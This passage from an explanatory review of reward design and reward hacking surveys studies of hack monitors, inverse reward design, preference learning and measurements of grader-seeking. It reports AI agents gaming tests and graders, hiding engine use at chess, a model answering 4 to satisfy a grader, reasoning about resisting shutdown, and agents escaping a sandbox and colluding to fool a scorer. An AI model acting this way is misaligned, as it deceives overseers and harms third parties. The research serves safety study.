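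Planted loopholes can also go unused during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group found it harder than expected to produce hacking with reinforcement learning, possibly because the Qwen 3 models it used don't generalize hacking from one problem to another. The absence of hacking in such a run may therefore reflect the model more than the environment.

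### Finding a hack in a long transcript

Designers can also have a language model review what an agent did. Gabor and colleagues found that this was highly effective at detecting unambiguous hacks in short programming tasks, and that held-out tests added little.

Long research tasks are harder to monitor. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta built HackBench from 169 runs in which AI agents worked on machine learning problems. The monitor has to identify which commands in a run are part of a hack. A typical run has 264 commands and over a million characters, but only one such command.

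Of the eight models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest F1 score, 64.88 out of 100, and the lowest score was 32.33. F1 combines the share of flagged commands that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged. For example, if a run has one hacking command and a monitor flags that command plus an innocent one, the shares are 50% and 100%, and F1 is about 67.

Claude Opus 5 may miss fewer than a third of hacked runs, because a monitor could notice that something was wrong and still point to the wrong command. Every run in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms on honest work. In 128 of the runs, a language model inserted the hack afterwards. The other 41 hacks occurred naturally, but Li and colleagues found them by screening with another model, so the benchmark leaves out any hacks that this model missed.

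### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their checkers well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They propose that researchers report the following:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its name, version and settings, how it extracts answers, and its coverage; separately, the grader for the final evaluation |
| Errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; whether the errors are random; results of attacks on any model that acts as a checker |
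| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward; both the final and the best version of the model; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs that reward responses at random or only for their format; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the rewards themselves are right, as well as the labels behind them |
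| Data | An audit of the reference answers; filtering of example responses by true reward; the checker's verdicts and the code |

Measuring errors at both the start and the end of training is probably the most valuable test, because nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses. The comparison with random rewards would catch cases like that of the Qwen model discussed earlier.

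### What a clean result leaves open

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested a strict arithmetic checker on 120 wrong answers per run, and the checker accepted none of them. The paper notes that this result covers only the generated cases, not all possible responses. A checker that wrongly accepts one wrong answer in a thousand would pass a test of 120 random wrong answers 89% of the time (0.999<sup>120</sup>), and a 95% chance of catching the error would take about 3,000 wrong answers. An error that rare can still matter, since the trick in the earlier example went from 0.1% of responses to half of them in three rounds.

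More cases help only if they resemble what the policy will write. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that retrained judges on the meaningless tokens known to fool them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. They also cite a model for scoring reasoning steps that withstood a standard adversarial attack, but a policy exploited it during training.

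A stronger policy may also find errors that a weaker attacker missed. Both attackers faced the same tests on Rajan's 49 tasks, but an auditor who stopped after Sonnet 4 would have cleared at least 17 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit in a single run.

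## Revising the reward when unforeseen cases arise

The tests described so far compare a checker's verdict with a known correct one. They don't work for cases where nobody has decided what the correct verdict is. When such a case turns up, designers have to decide on the verdict and then change the reward.

An ordinary phrase can leave an unforeseen case unsettled. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays one game of chess against a strong program. The prompt told Astra that this was a test of "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The chess engine Stockfish was available in the same environment. Astra used it in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

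Hoang then linked the phrase to a short definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition didn't forbid engines. Astra read it at the start of each of 5 new runs, never used the engine and lost every game. Simply replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 run in 10.

This experiment concerns an instruction, not a reward function, and nobody trained Astra on the results. A win with the engine would have scored 1 under either wording, so a model trained on that score would have received full reward for such a win however carefully the prompt defined "ability".

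But the experiment does show that a phrase can seem clear and still be ambiguous. A human player's chess ability clearly excludes help from an engine, but this is less clear for a model that OpenAI trained to use tools, since a customer may care mostly about what the model can do with them. Hoang grants that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves, but argues that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one.

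The new wording may also have worked for other reasons. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a different task, where one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line didn't clarify the task, but with it Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden or unintended shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* reports a small pilot in which Astra used the engine in 3 of 10 games, and in none of 10 after it received an agreement about honesty that didn't mention engines. A definition of "your own ability" might likewise have led Astra to suspect that somebody was checking.

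A reader of Hoang's post raised a more practical objection. Hoang tried 41 more wordings and kept the most promising one, but someone relying on a model has to know beforehand which wording will work.

### How contracts deal with gaps

People who hire other people have the same difficulty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. In economic theory, an ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

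Contracts have gaps for several reasons that also apply to rewards. Nobody can foresee every case, and covering the cases people do foresee takes time. Courts cannot verify some conditions, just as programs cannot compute some. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a third party decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for them.

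The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot gets points for carrying boxes and loses none for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker would walk around the vase, even if her contract paid her per box and didn't mention vases. Courts and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she knows roughly what they are. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

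Adding "don't break vases" to the reward wouldn't reproduce her judgement. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. If the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, the right choice may change again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programming a community's norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building AI that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against them.

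This was a research programme in 2018, but a language-model judge can now do a good part of it, because a designer can prompt it to assess whether people would object to what the robot did. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

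A court's ruling settles what the parties owe each other when neither the contract nor custom covers a case, but a language model used as a judge can only predict what the household would say about the half-finished jigsaw. If the household hasn't made up its mind, there is no decision yet to predict, and training will treat the model's guess as the answer.

Contract theory also covers goals that are only partly measurable. If schools paid teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers would spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might similarly need to reward a self-driving car for speed less strongly than they could, so that a much less reliable reward for letting other drivers in still has some effect.

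### Reading a written reward as evidence

A robot could avoid some of these mistakes if it treated its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and considered which situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a method. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward for the terrain she expects, dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

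The method assumes that Alice probably wrote a reward that works well in the environment she was thinking of. In symbols,

P(w<sub>written</sub> | w<sub>intended</sub>) ∝ exp(β × w<sub>intended</sub> · φ).

Each w lists the points per square for each terrain. The vector φ gives the average number of squares of each terrain the robot crosses if it follows the written reward in Alice's training environment. The product w<sub>intended</sub> · φ is what that behaviour is really worth to her. The number β expresses how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this probability by how plausible each intended reward was beforehand.

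Suppose the training map has two equally long routes to the target, one over 5 squares of dirt and the other over 5 squares of grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 point per grass square, so the robot takes the dirt route. For simplicity, assume that the only other reward she could have written was +1 per grass square, that dirt is worth 0 under both rewards, and that β is 1.

- If she intended −1 per grass square, her written reward leads to a route worth 0 and the alternative to one worth −5. The probability that she would write what she did is e<sup>0</sup> / (e<sup>0</sup> + e<sup>−5</sup>), or 99.3%.
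- If she intended +1 per grass square, the alternative would have led to a route worth 5. The probability is e<sup>0</sup> / (e<sup>0</sup> + e<sup>5</sup>), or 0.7%.

If both intentions seemed equally likely beforehand, the robot is now 99.3% sure that Alice wants it to avoid grass.

Alice's code also gives lava 0 points, because she never thought about it. Neither training route crosses lava, so lava adds nothing to w<sub>intended</sub> · φ whether she would value it at −10, 0 or +10. Her written reward is equally probable in all three cases, so the robot can't infer from the zero how she would value lava.

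Now the robot finds a shortcut that crosses two squares of lava and saves four steps, each of which costs 1 point.

| Points per lava square | Value of the shortcut compared with the detour |
|---|---|
| −10 | −16 |
| 0 | +4 |
| +10 | +24 |

If the three values are equally likely, the shortcut is worth +4 on average, so a robot that maximized the average would walk into the lava despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward it considers plausible, and it takes the detour.

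They tested the method on randomly generated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while robots that used the method mostly avoided it. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could only answer "dirt", "grass" or "target". The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robot using the method had a harder inference to make because it had to work from routes planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a simple weighted sum of the raw readings.

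The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but conflicting readings for some squares in the test. The written reward used only one sensor. A robot that followed this reward literally went to squares that scored well on that sensor's readings, whereas the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors' readings supported.

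A drawback of planning for the worst is that the robot would have avoided the unfamiliar terrain even if it had been gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums and that designers' errors are random rather than systematic. But the participants who wrote rewards for the hungry agent mostly made the same mistake of judging states one at a time.

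The robot also needs to know which situations the designer had in mind. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot must have a model of the training environment, the set of rewards the designer could have chosen from, and the behaviour each would produce. For a household robot, nobody has a list of the situations its designers imagined. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by allowing a separate reward for each of several environments. The method then combines these rewards as evidence about a single intention.

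Inverse reward design assumes that the designer already has an intended reward, at least implicitly. That assumption fits the lava case, because Alice would have ruled out lava immediately if she had thought of it. For the jigsaw, or the question of whether a model's "ability" includes its tools, there may be no such reward to infer. The most the robot can do then is recognize that it doesn't know and ask, which forces somebody to decide.

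### Learning the reward from people's choices

Designers can also let people answer such questions one case at a time. A reward model can learn from people's choices between pairs of clips, as in the backflip work.

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, gives the usual formula. The reward model assigns points to each step, and the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

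P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(total for A − total for B)</sup>).

If the model gives clip A 3 points and clip B 2, it predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. If people choose B more than 27% of the time, training moves the totals closer together or reverses their order. Nobody has to define what makes a clip good, and people can judge new kinds of cases as they arise.

The formula handles disagreement less well. Suppose a family compares a clip of the robot putting the jigsaw away with a clip of it leaving the jigsaw alone, and half the family chooses each. The formula fits these choices best by giving both clips the same total reward, as if the family were indifferent, even though everyone in it may have a strong preference.

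Human judgement also takes time and is sometimes mistaken. Byrnes (2025) discusses both limits with a reader in the comments on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, using the example of a person who presses a reward button when an agent has done well. The reader argues that having people grade the work destroys most of the value of automating it. People might also press the button because a plan sounds plausible and flatters them, then regret it when the plan fails.

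Byrnes replies that people who reward an agent by pressing a button could wait until they see the result, or undo whatever the agent learned from a press they regret. For example, someone who asks an agent to earn a billion dollars can check a bank account once at the end. Waiting makes judgements rarer and better informed, but it works only if the agent can learn from so few rewards. Waiting doesn't help when the result is hard to judge. Byrnes's example is research on AI alignment, where experts have disagreed for years, so people would press the button for arguments that convinced them, whether or not those arguments were right.

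Other work tries to learn more from each human judgement. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind algorithm that updates the reward model as choices arrive and tracks how uncertain the model is. They report that it needs far less human data than standard methods. Van Roy suggests that an AI could compare two long runs and briefly explain its preference, so a person only has to agree or disagree. This would save effort, but a convincing wrong explanation could introduce new mistakes.

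Van Roy also recommends learning about the reward while the system is in use. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the story would have ended better if the genie had asked, "are you really sure? even food?" A system that tracks its uncertainty can ask only when a wrong guess would do serious damage.

### Mistaking means for ends

Even an accurate choice can mislead a reward model. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage confusing means with ends can do.

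They use an example with three states. In the common state, the agent earns no points and has a small chance at each step of moving to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which earns it many points and returns it to the common state.

Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the agent typically spends 100 steps in the common state, so a full cycle takes about 102 steps. Now suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because people liked seeing the agent get closer to the goal.

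| Policy | Learned reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going to the goal | 21 / 102 = 0.21 | 19 / 102 = 0.19 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

The agent that maximizes the learned reward stops just short of the goal and stays there, which is the worst possible policy by the intended reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, mixing any fixed share of a state's expected future reward into its own reward has this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

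They also prove that the usual method can produce this mixture. The formula above assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, and compare single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the future promise, apart from a constant. In that case, using the formula accidentally adds hints to the reward, much like those Popov and colleagues added deliberately when they taught an arm to stack bricks.

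In a 2018 study, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with rewards learned from human demonstrations and choices. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on its top rung indefinitely.

The theorem about the three-state example doesn't extend to other environments, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general result to future work. They expect problems where valuable states are hard to revisit and states that merely look promising are easy to revisit. Their example is a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later ask for longer. A reward learned from transcripts may give credit for the one-minute exercise. Because a cured patient stops coming,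 the AI could get more reward by repeating that exercise forever.

In the lecture notes, Van Roy describes one remedy, a formula that adds the expected future value of each clip's final state to the clip's total reward so that training can estimate rewards and expectations separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult, and in their example even a slight mixture of the two causes the failure.

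### A reward that users adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to reduce the role of human judgement without removing it. They object to rewards that come from an expert who rates an action before anyone knows its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. For example, the reward for a cake recipe could depend on whether someone who ate the cake found it tasty, rather than on an expert's judgment from reading the recipe. Heart rate, exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels could also serve as grounded rewards.

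No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that selects and combines several. The network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is.

Suppose the network starts by giving 1 point per thousand steps and 1 point per hour of sleep. A plan with early morning walks produces 12,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, for 17 points. A gentler plan produces 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep, for 16. The agent recommends the early walks, and the user complains of exhaustion. The network then raises sleep to 2 points per hour, and the agent switches to the gentler plan, which now scores 24 against 22. The user never had to say how much an hour of sleep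 is worth. A few complaints like this could guide a great deal of automatic learning.

Revising the reward is a promising way to handle preferences that people discover only by living with the results. Someone may not know how much sleep they would trade for fitness until they have tried it. The written reward in inverse reward design can't contain that information, because the designer doesn't have it yet.

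### When the feedback becomes a target

Byrnes objects that the agent can influence all of these measurements. It could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to make them sleep more, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. A very capable agent could force the user to exercise. Silver suggested on a podcast that the system would choose a different combination of rewards if people showed signs of distress, but added that much research remained to be done. Byrnes replies that if those signs affect the reward, the agent can earn more reward by forcing or altering people to show less distress.

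Adjusting the network doesn't remove the problem if every setting has a similar flaw. In the fitness example, any positive weight on steps rewards shaking the tracker, and moving all the weight to sleep increases the incentive to drug the user. Byrnes compares choosing among such rewards to choosing a spot in a snake pit. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the human feedback could instead be the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes answers that the agent would then have a direct reason to manipulate the person giving the feedback.

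Much of this can be answered for present systems. An agent that can't force or deceive its user has little way to earn good feedback except by doing well, and users who are no fitter after a month will notice that the step count is wrong. Byrnes agrees that the ordinary cycle of training an agent, seeing what it does wrong and changing the reward is a great approach for today.

Byrnes is concerned that an agent that plans well enough will foresee that its programmers might edit it or shut it down, and will treat this as one more obstacle to plan around. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise note that an agent that expects a new reward might withhold information to keep the old one. Revision then stops working when an error has become most serious. It is unknown how capable an agent must be for this to happen, and the reader in the comments suggests that reward hacking may have to be largely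 solved before agents become that capable.

The comparison with a snake pit is also stronger than the argument for it. Byrnes challenges people to write down a reward and offers to show how an agent could exploit it. This tests individual proposals well, but it can't show that every reward in a large family is bad. A network that reads the user's conversations could learn to penalize threats and drugging, as well as to weigh steps against sleep. It would then resemble a language-model judge and make similar errors. Byrnes thinks that a suitable reward function probably exists, though nobody has found one.

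Designers could instead limit how far ahead the agent plans. If the reward covers only the next hour, the agent has little reason to prepare an elaborate scheme. Byrnes accepts that this might help, but it would also rule out the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton consider a main advantage of their approach.

Inverse reward design suggests treating feedback as evidence about what the user wants instead of as the thing to maximize. A threatened user's praise for a plan is no evidence that the plan is good, so an agent designed to learn the user's preferences would gain nothing from making the threat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such an agent may value human input. But it would need an accurate model of how people's answers relate to their wishes, which somebody has to write or train. If that model treated coaxed praise as sincere, the agent would again have a reason to coax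 praise from users.

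## What agents learn from a reward that is sometimes wrong

An agent that aims to help its user and one that aims to win the user's praise behave the same as long as helping is the only way to earn praise, so a reward function that scores only behaviour scores them equally. Even after fixing every error in the reward, designers therefore still don't know what the agent has learned to pursue.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward contained no error, since the agent got points only for the coin.

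At least three motives fit that training history, and they lead to different behaviour once the game changes. The last column adds a hypothetical switch that gives more points than the coin.

| Motive | Coin on the right | Coin on the left | Coin on the left, and a switch that adds points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs right | Runs left | Runs left |
| Run right | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
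| Earn points | Runs right | Runs left | Presses the switch |

Training only covered the first situation, so the rewards did not favour any of these goals over the others. Moving the coin around during training would have ruled out running right as the goal, but an agent pursuing points would still have behaved exactly like one pursuing the coin.

A faulty reward can also favour the wrong motive. Suppose a language model trains on 100 programming tasks, and the tests for five of them pass only programs that reproduce an old bug, as flipt's tests did. A policy that solves every task as described earns 95 points, while one that works out what will pass the tests earns 100. Both would earn 100 if the tests were correct. The five bad tasks can change how the model approaches the other 95, although it might instead learn a narrow exception for those five.

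Byrnes uses the term goal misgeneralization for cases where the learned value function and the reward function disagree in a new situation. His clearest example in *Reward Function Design* is a person who avoids an addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce a high reward in the brain, but the person never tries it because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. Most people would approve of this, but in an AI the same behavior would mean the agent was overriding the reward its programmer wrote.

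Further training can correct some mistaken values, because the reward arrives after the agent acts and adjusts the value function for next time. But if a mistaken value leads the agent to copy itself out of the laboratory, the correction comes too late to prevent the escape.

### Too close a fit or too loose

Because the reward is sometimes wrong, designers might prefer an agent that doesn't learn it too well. Byrnes explores this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), which describes an AGI with two learning processes. One learns how the world works, and the other uses the reward to adjust what the agent wants. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function, including its errors. For example, a vacuum cleaner that started out wanting to pick dust off the floor would come to want to spill its bin.

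Byrnes doubts that it would help to stop adjusting an agent's desires while they are still good. Programmers do something similar when they stop training a model before it starts to memorize noise in its data. That works because the real pattern is usually simpler than the noise, so the model learns it first. Byrnes doubts that intended goals are simpler than the unintended ones. "Don't mislead people" is no simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the agent to learn the second one first because it directly encounters people's annoyance at catching a lie. If he is right, the agent's desires are never good, so there is no right moment to stop.

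Byrnes is more hopeful about blocking only some updates, which is how he thinks human compassion works. He suggests that the brain learns to recognize other people's feelings while they are physically present. When they are absent, it keeps using what it learned but stops updating it. A person can therefore feel bad about wronging a friend who will never find out, and repeatedly getting away with it doesn't weaken the feeling. Byrnes calls this account oversimplified, and nobody has turned it into a reward function for an AGI.

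Designers could also try to install a desire directly by finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent, marking it as extremely desirable, and preventing later training from weakening it. Byrnes proposed a version of this in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it.

Byrnes worries most about what happens to the concept afterwards. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, which shift as the agent learns more. Eventually the agent considers an action that fits some of the associations very well and others badly. His example is an agent that wants to respect people's control over their own lives and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would keep thinking until one answer felt right. The agent has no human feelings to guide it, so it might choose almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. This is Waismann's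 open texture again, but here the agent has to decide the unforeseen case, possibly after its designers can no longer correct it.

Byrnes thinks people underestimate this difficulty because "human flourishing" largely means "good". When they ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they use their whole moral judgement to decide, so the concept seems to apply to new cases without further definition.

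One could object that language models already answer such questions sensibly. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases aren't new to the model in the way the present day would be new to an ancient Egyptian. One commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that models such as Claude do reason about unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they acquired from human text and later training. Much of human morality seems to come from culture and argument more than instinct, since people lived beside slaves for most of history without objecting. If morality can spread through culture, a model trained on that culture may have learned a good part of it.

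The commenter has better evidence about present models, while Byrnes is making a prediction about much more capable ones. He expects such failures to be blatant, but admits this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

### Does the agent want the reward?

The danger of fitting the reward too closely depends on whether training shifts the agent's desires toward the reward itself. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that most trained agents will not become reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

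Turner asks readers to imagine a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button exists and that pressing it would change its own future behaviour. Turner sees no reason for the robot to press it, because the robot's earlier decisions were about trash, so training has strengthened an interest in trash. The robot would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would make it care about buttons.

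Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, as many people say in reply, but Turner points out that it selects equally for anything that reliably comes with reward. If the trash can stands in a blue room, training also selects for robots that end up near blue walls, yet few people expect a robot obsessed with blue. Likewise, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most humans have other priorities.

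Some textbook theorems guarantee that an algorithm will eventually find the highest-scoring policy, but they assume the agent keeps exploring until it has tried everything. A real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

Turner concludes that researchers should ask which habits of thought each reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward that is safe to maximize.

This is a good argument against assuming that an agent wants its reward, but it gives little reason to worry less about a faulty one. OpenAI's boat circled the lagoon because circling had earned points, and it would have done so whether or not it cared about points. A model can likewise learn to hard-code the answers to unit tests without wanting reward. Turner's argument gives reason to think an agent is less likely to take control of its reward signal, but it doesn't make other kinds of reward hacking less likely.

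Agents can also learn to exploit a flaw in the reward even when solving the task would score higher. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which simulated agents were rewarded for satisfying needs and had an easy action that reset those needs. Solving the task was the best policy under that reward, but the agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task. A designer who checked only which policy scored highest would have missed the problem.

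Byrnes agrees with part of Turner's view. Turner quotes his complaint that even experts talk sloppily, as if agents plan to maximize future reward. In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that a trained agent might or might not know or care about its reward function, depending on the algorithm. He also accepts that an agent will usually protect its existing goals. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a man several years into a nuclear disarmament project who refuses a meditation workshop because it would leave him content with the world as it is.

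But an agent that protects its desires will also protect bad ones. The desires it has by the time it can protect them may depend on the order of its training tasks, or even on the random numbers used to start training. Byrnes therefore thinks Turner's robot avoids the errors in its reward only because it fits that reward loosely, and that the loose fit also causes these problems.

Turner and Byrnes also discuss different kinds of agent. Turner's essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, such as GRPO. Byrnes's AGI has a separate value function that training keeps pulling toward the reward, so it is less likely to settle on something else. Turner also notes that he had not yet analysed the effect of starting with a language model. This matters because the trash robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model has already been trained on text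 about reward functions before it receives its first reward.

### Incentives on a diagram

Designers can work out which behaviour a reward favours without settling what the agent wants. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues in which the designer draws a causal diagram of the agent's situation. For the vacuum cleaner, arrows would run from the robot's choice of action to the dust on the floor and the dust in the intake, from the dust in the intake to the sensor reading, and from the reading to the reward.

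The robot has an incentive to control the reading, because a path of arrows runs from its choice through the reading to the reward. It has no such incentive to control its owner's satisfaction, because no arrow leads from that to the reward. The method also identifies what the best policy has to respond to, such as where the dust is.

Designers can use an analysis like this to foresee the possibility of the spilled bin before they build anything, but not to predict whether the robot will learn to spill. As *Incentive-Responsive Agents* puts it in economic terms, an incentive that doesn't enter the agent's decision problem has zero elasticity, meaning that changing it has no effect on the agent's behavior.

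### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have tested whether training makes language models more inclined to seek high scores from their graders. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that ordinary tests can't show this, because a model seeking a high score behaves the same as one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

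A model can follow the grader instead of the user when it believes that the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. Højmark and colleagues report a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

A model might distrust such hints in a prompt, so the researchers changed its beliefs by further training. They wrote two sets of fake news articles, academic papers and textbooks. One set implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other implied the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks.

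The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies do the same thing. Suppose the copy that believes graders like comprehensions writes them 80% of the time, and the other copy writes them 30% of the time. The gap is then 50 percentage points toward what graders are believed to like. If the documents had only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would be near zero.

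Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. The grader gap trended upward from early to late stages, whether the documents set the grader against the user or against OpenAI's leadership. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which counts against the explanation that later versions just absorb documents better.

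The same thing happened in a test of honesty, where the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Some copies believed that graders reward finishing at any cost, and others believed that graders reward admitting failure. These beliefs made little difference to the early version of the model but a large difference to the late one.

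The researchers also checked the method on models whose motives they had reason to know. One open model had a grader gap of 33 points on comprehensions, and a copy that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had a gap of 86. The gap changed far less in a second hacking model, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to hack less strongly.

These results count against a strong reading of Turner, since reinforcement learning did more here than strengthen useful programming habits, but they don't refute him. A model might please its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and the study deliberately counts that as reward-seeking. The study also covers only one developer's training run, and its models had not received the safety training that would normally precede release.

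Højmark and colleagues argue that even a faultless reward might not be enough, because a model that behaves well to satisfy a perfect grader could behave differently where it expects no grading. Penalizing the bad behaviour may not help either, since the model could revise its estimate of what graders reward.

### From small cheats to larger ones

A model might learn to cheat without any change in its motives. For example, it might learn to mark difficult tests to be skipped and never apply that trick to anything else. But if it has learned more generally that passing matters more than doing the task, it should also cheat where nobody rewarded cheating.

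*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* uses 8,993 tasks written by language models, which differ in how much harm cheating would do and in whether anyone is overseeing the work. Each prompt states how the reward will be calculated and gives enough information to work out whether cheating could succeed. After GPT-4.1 was trained on examples of cheating that did only minor harm, its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%.

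That is a large jump, but GPT-4.1 learned to cheat by imitating examples rather than by discovering that cheating was rewarded. The study is therefore evidence about how far the habit spreads once a model has it. The tasks were also imperfect; human reviewers found that 88% of the scenarios that allowed cheating reliably worked as intended.

Reinforcement learning provides similar evidence. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* cites findings from production training in which hacking learned in one environment led to broader misalignment. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic research from August 2026 also found that cheating during training progressed to more serious misbehaviour later.

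Faisal also describes a real case of cheating from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The incident happened during testing and doesn't show which rewards, if any, taught the agents to act this way.

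Developers can also miss such behaviour before release. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### How often released models cheat

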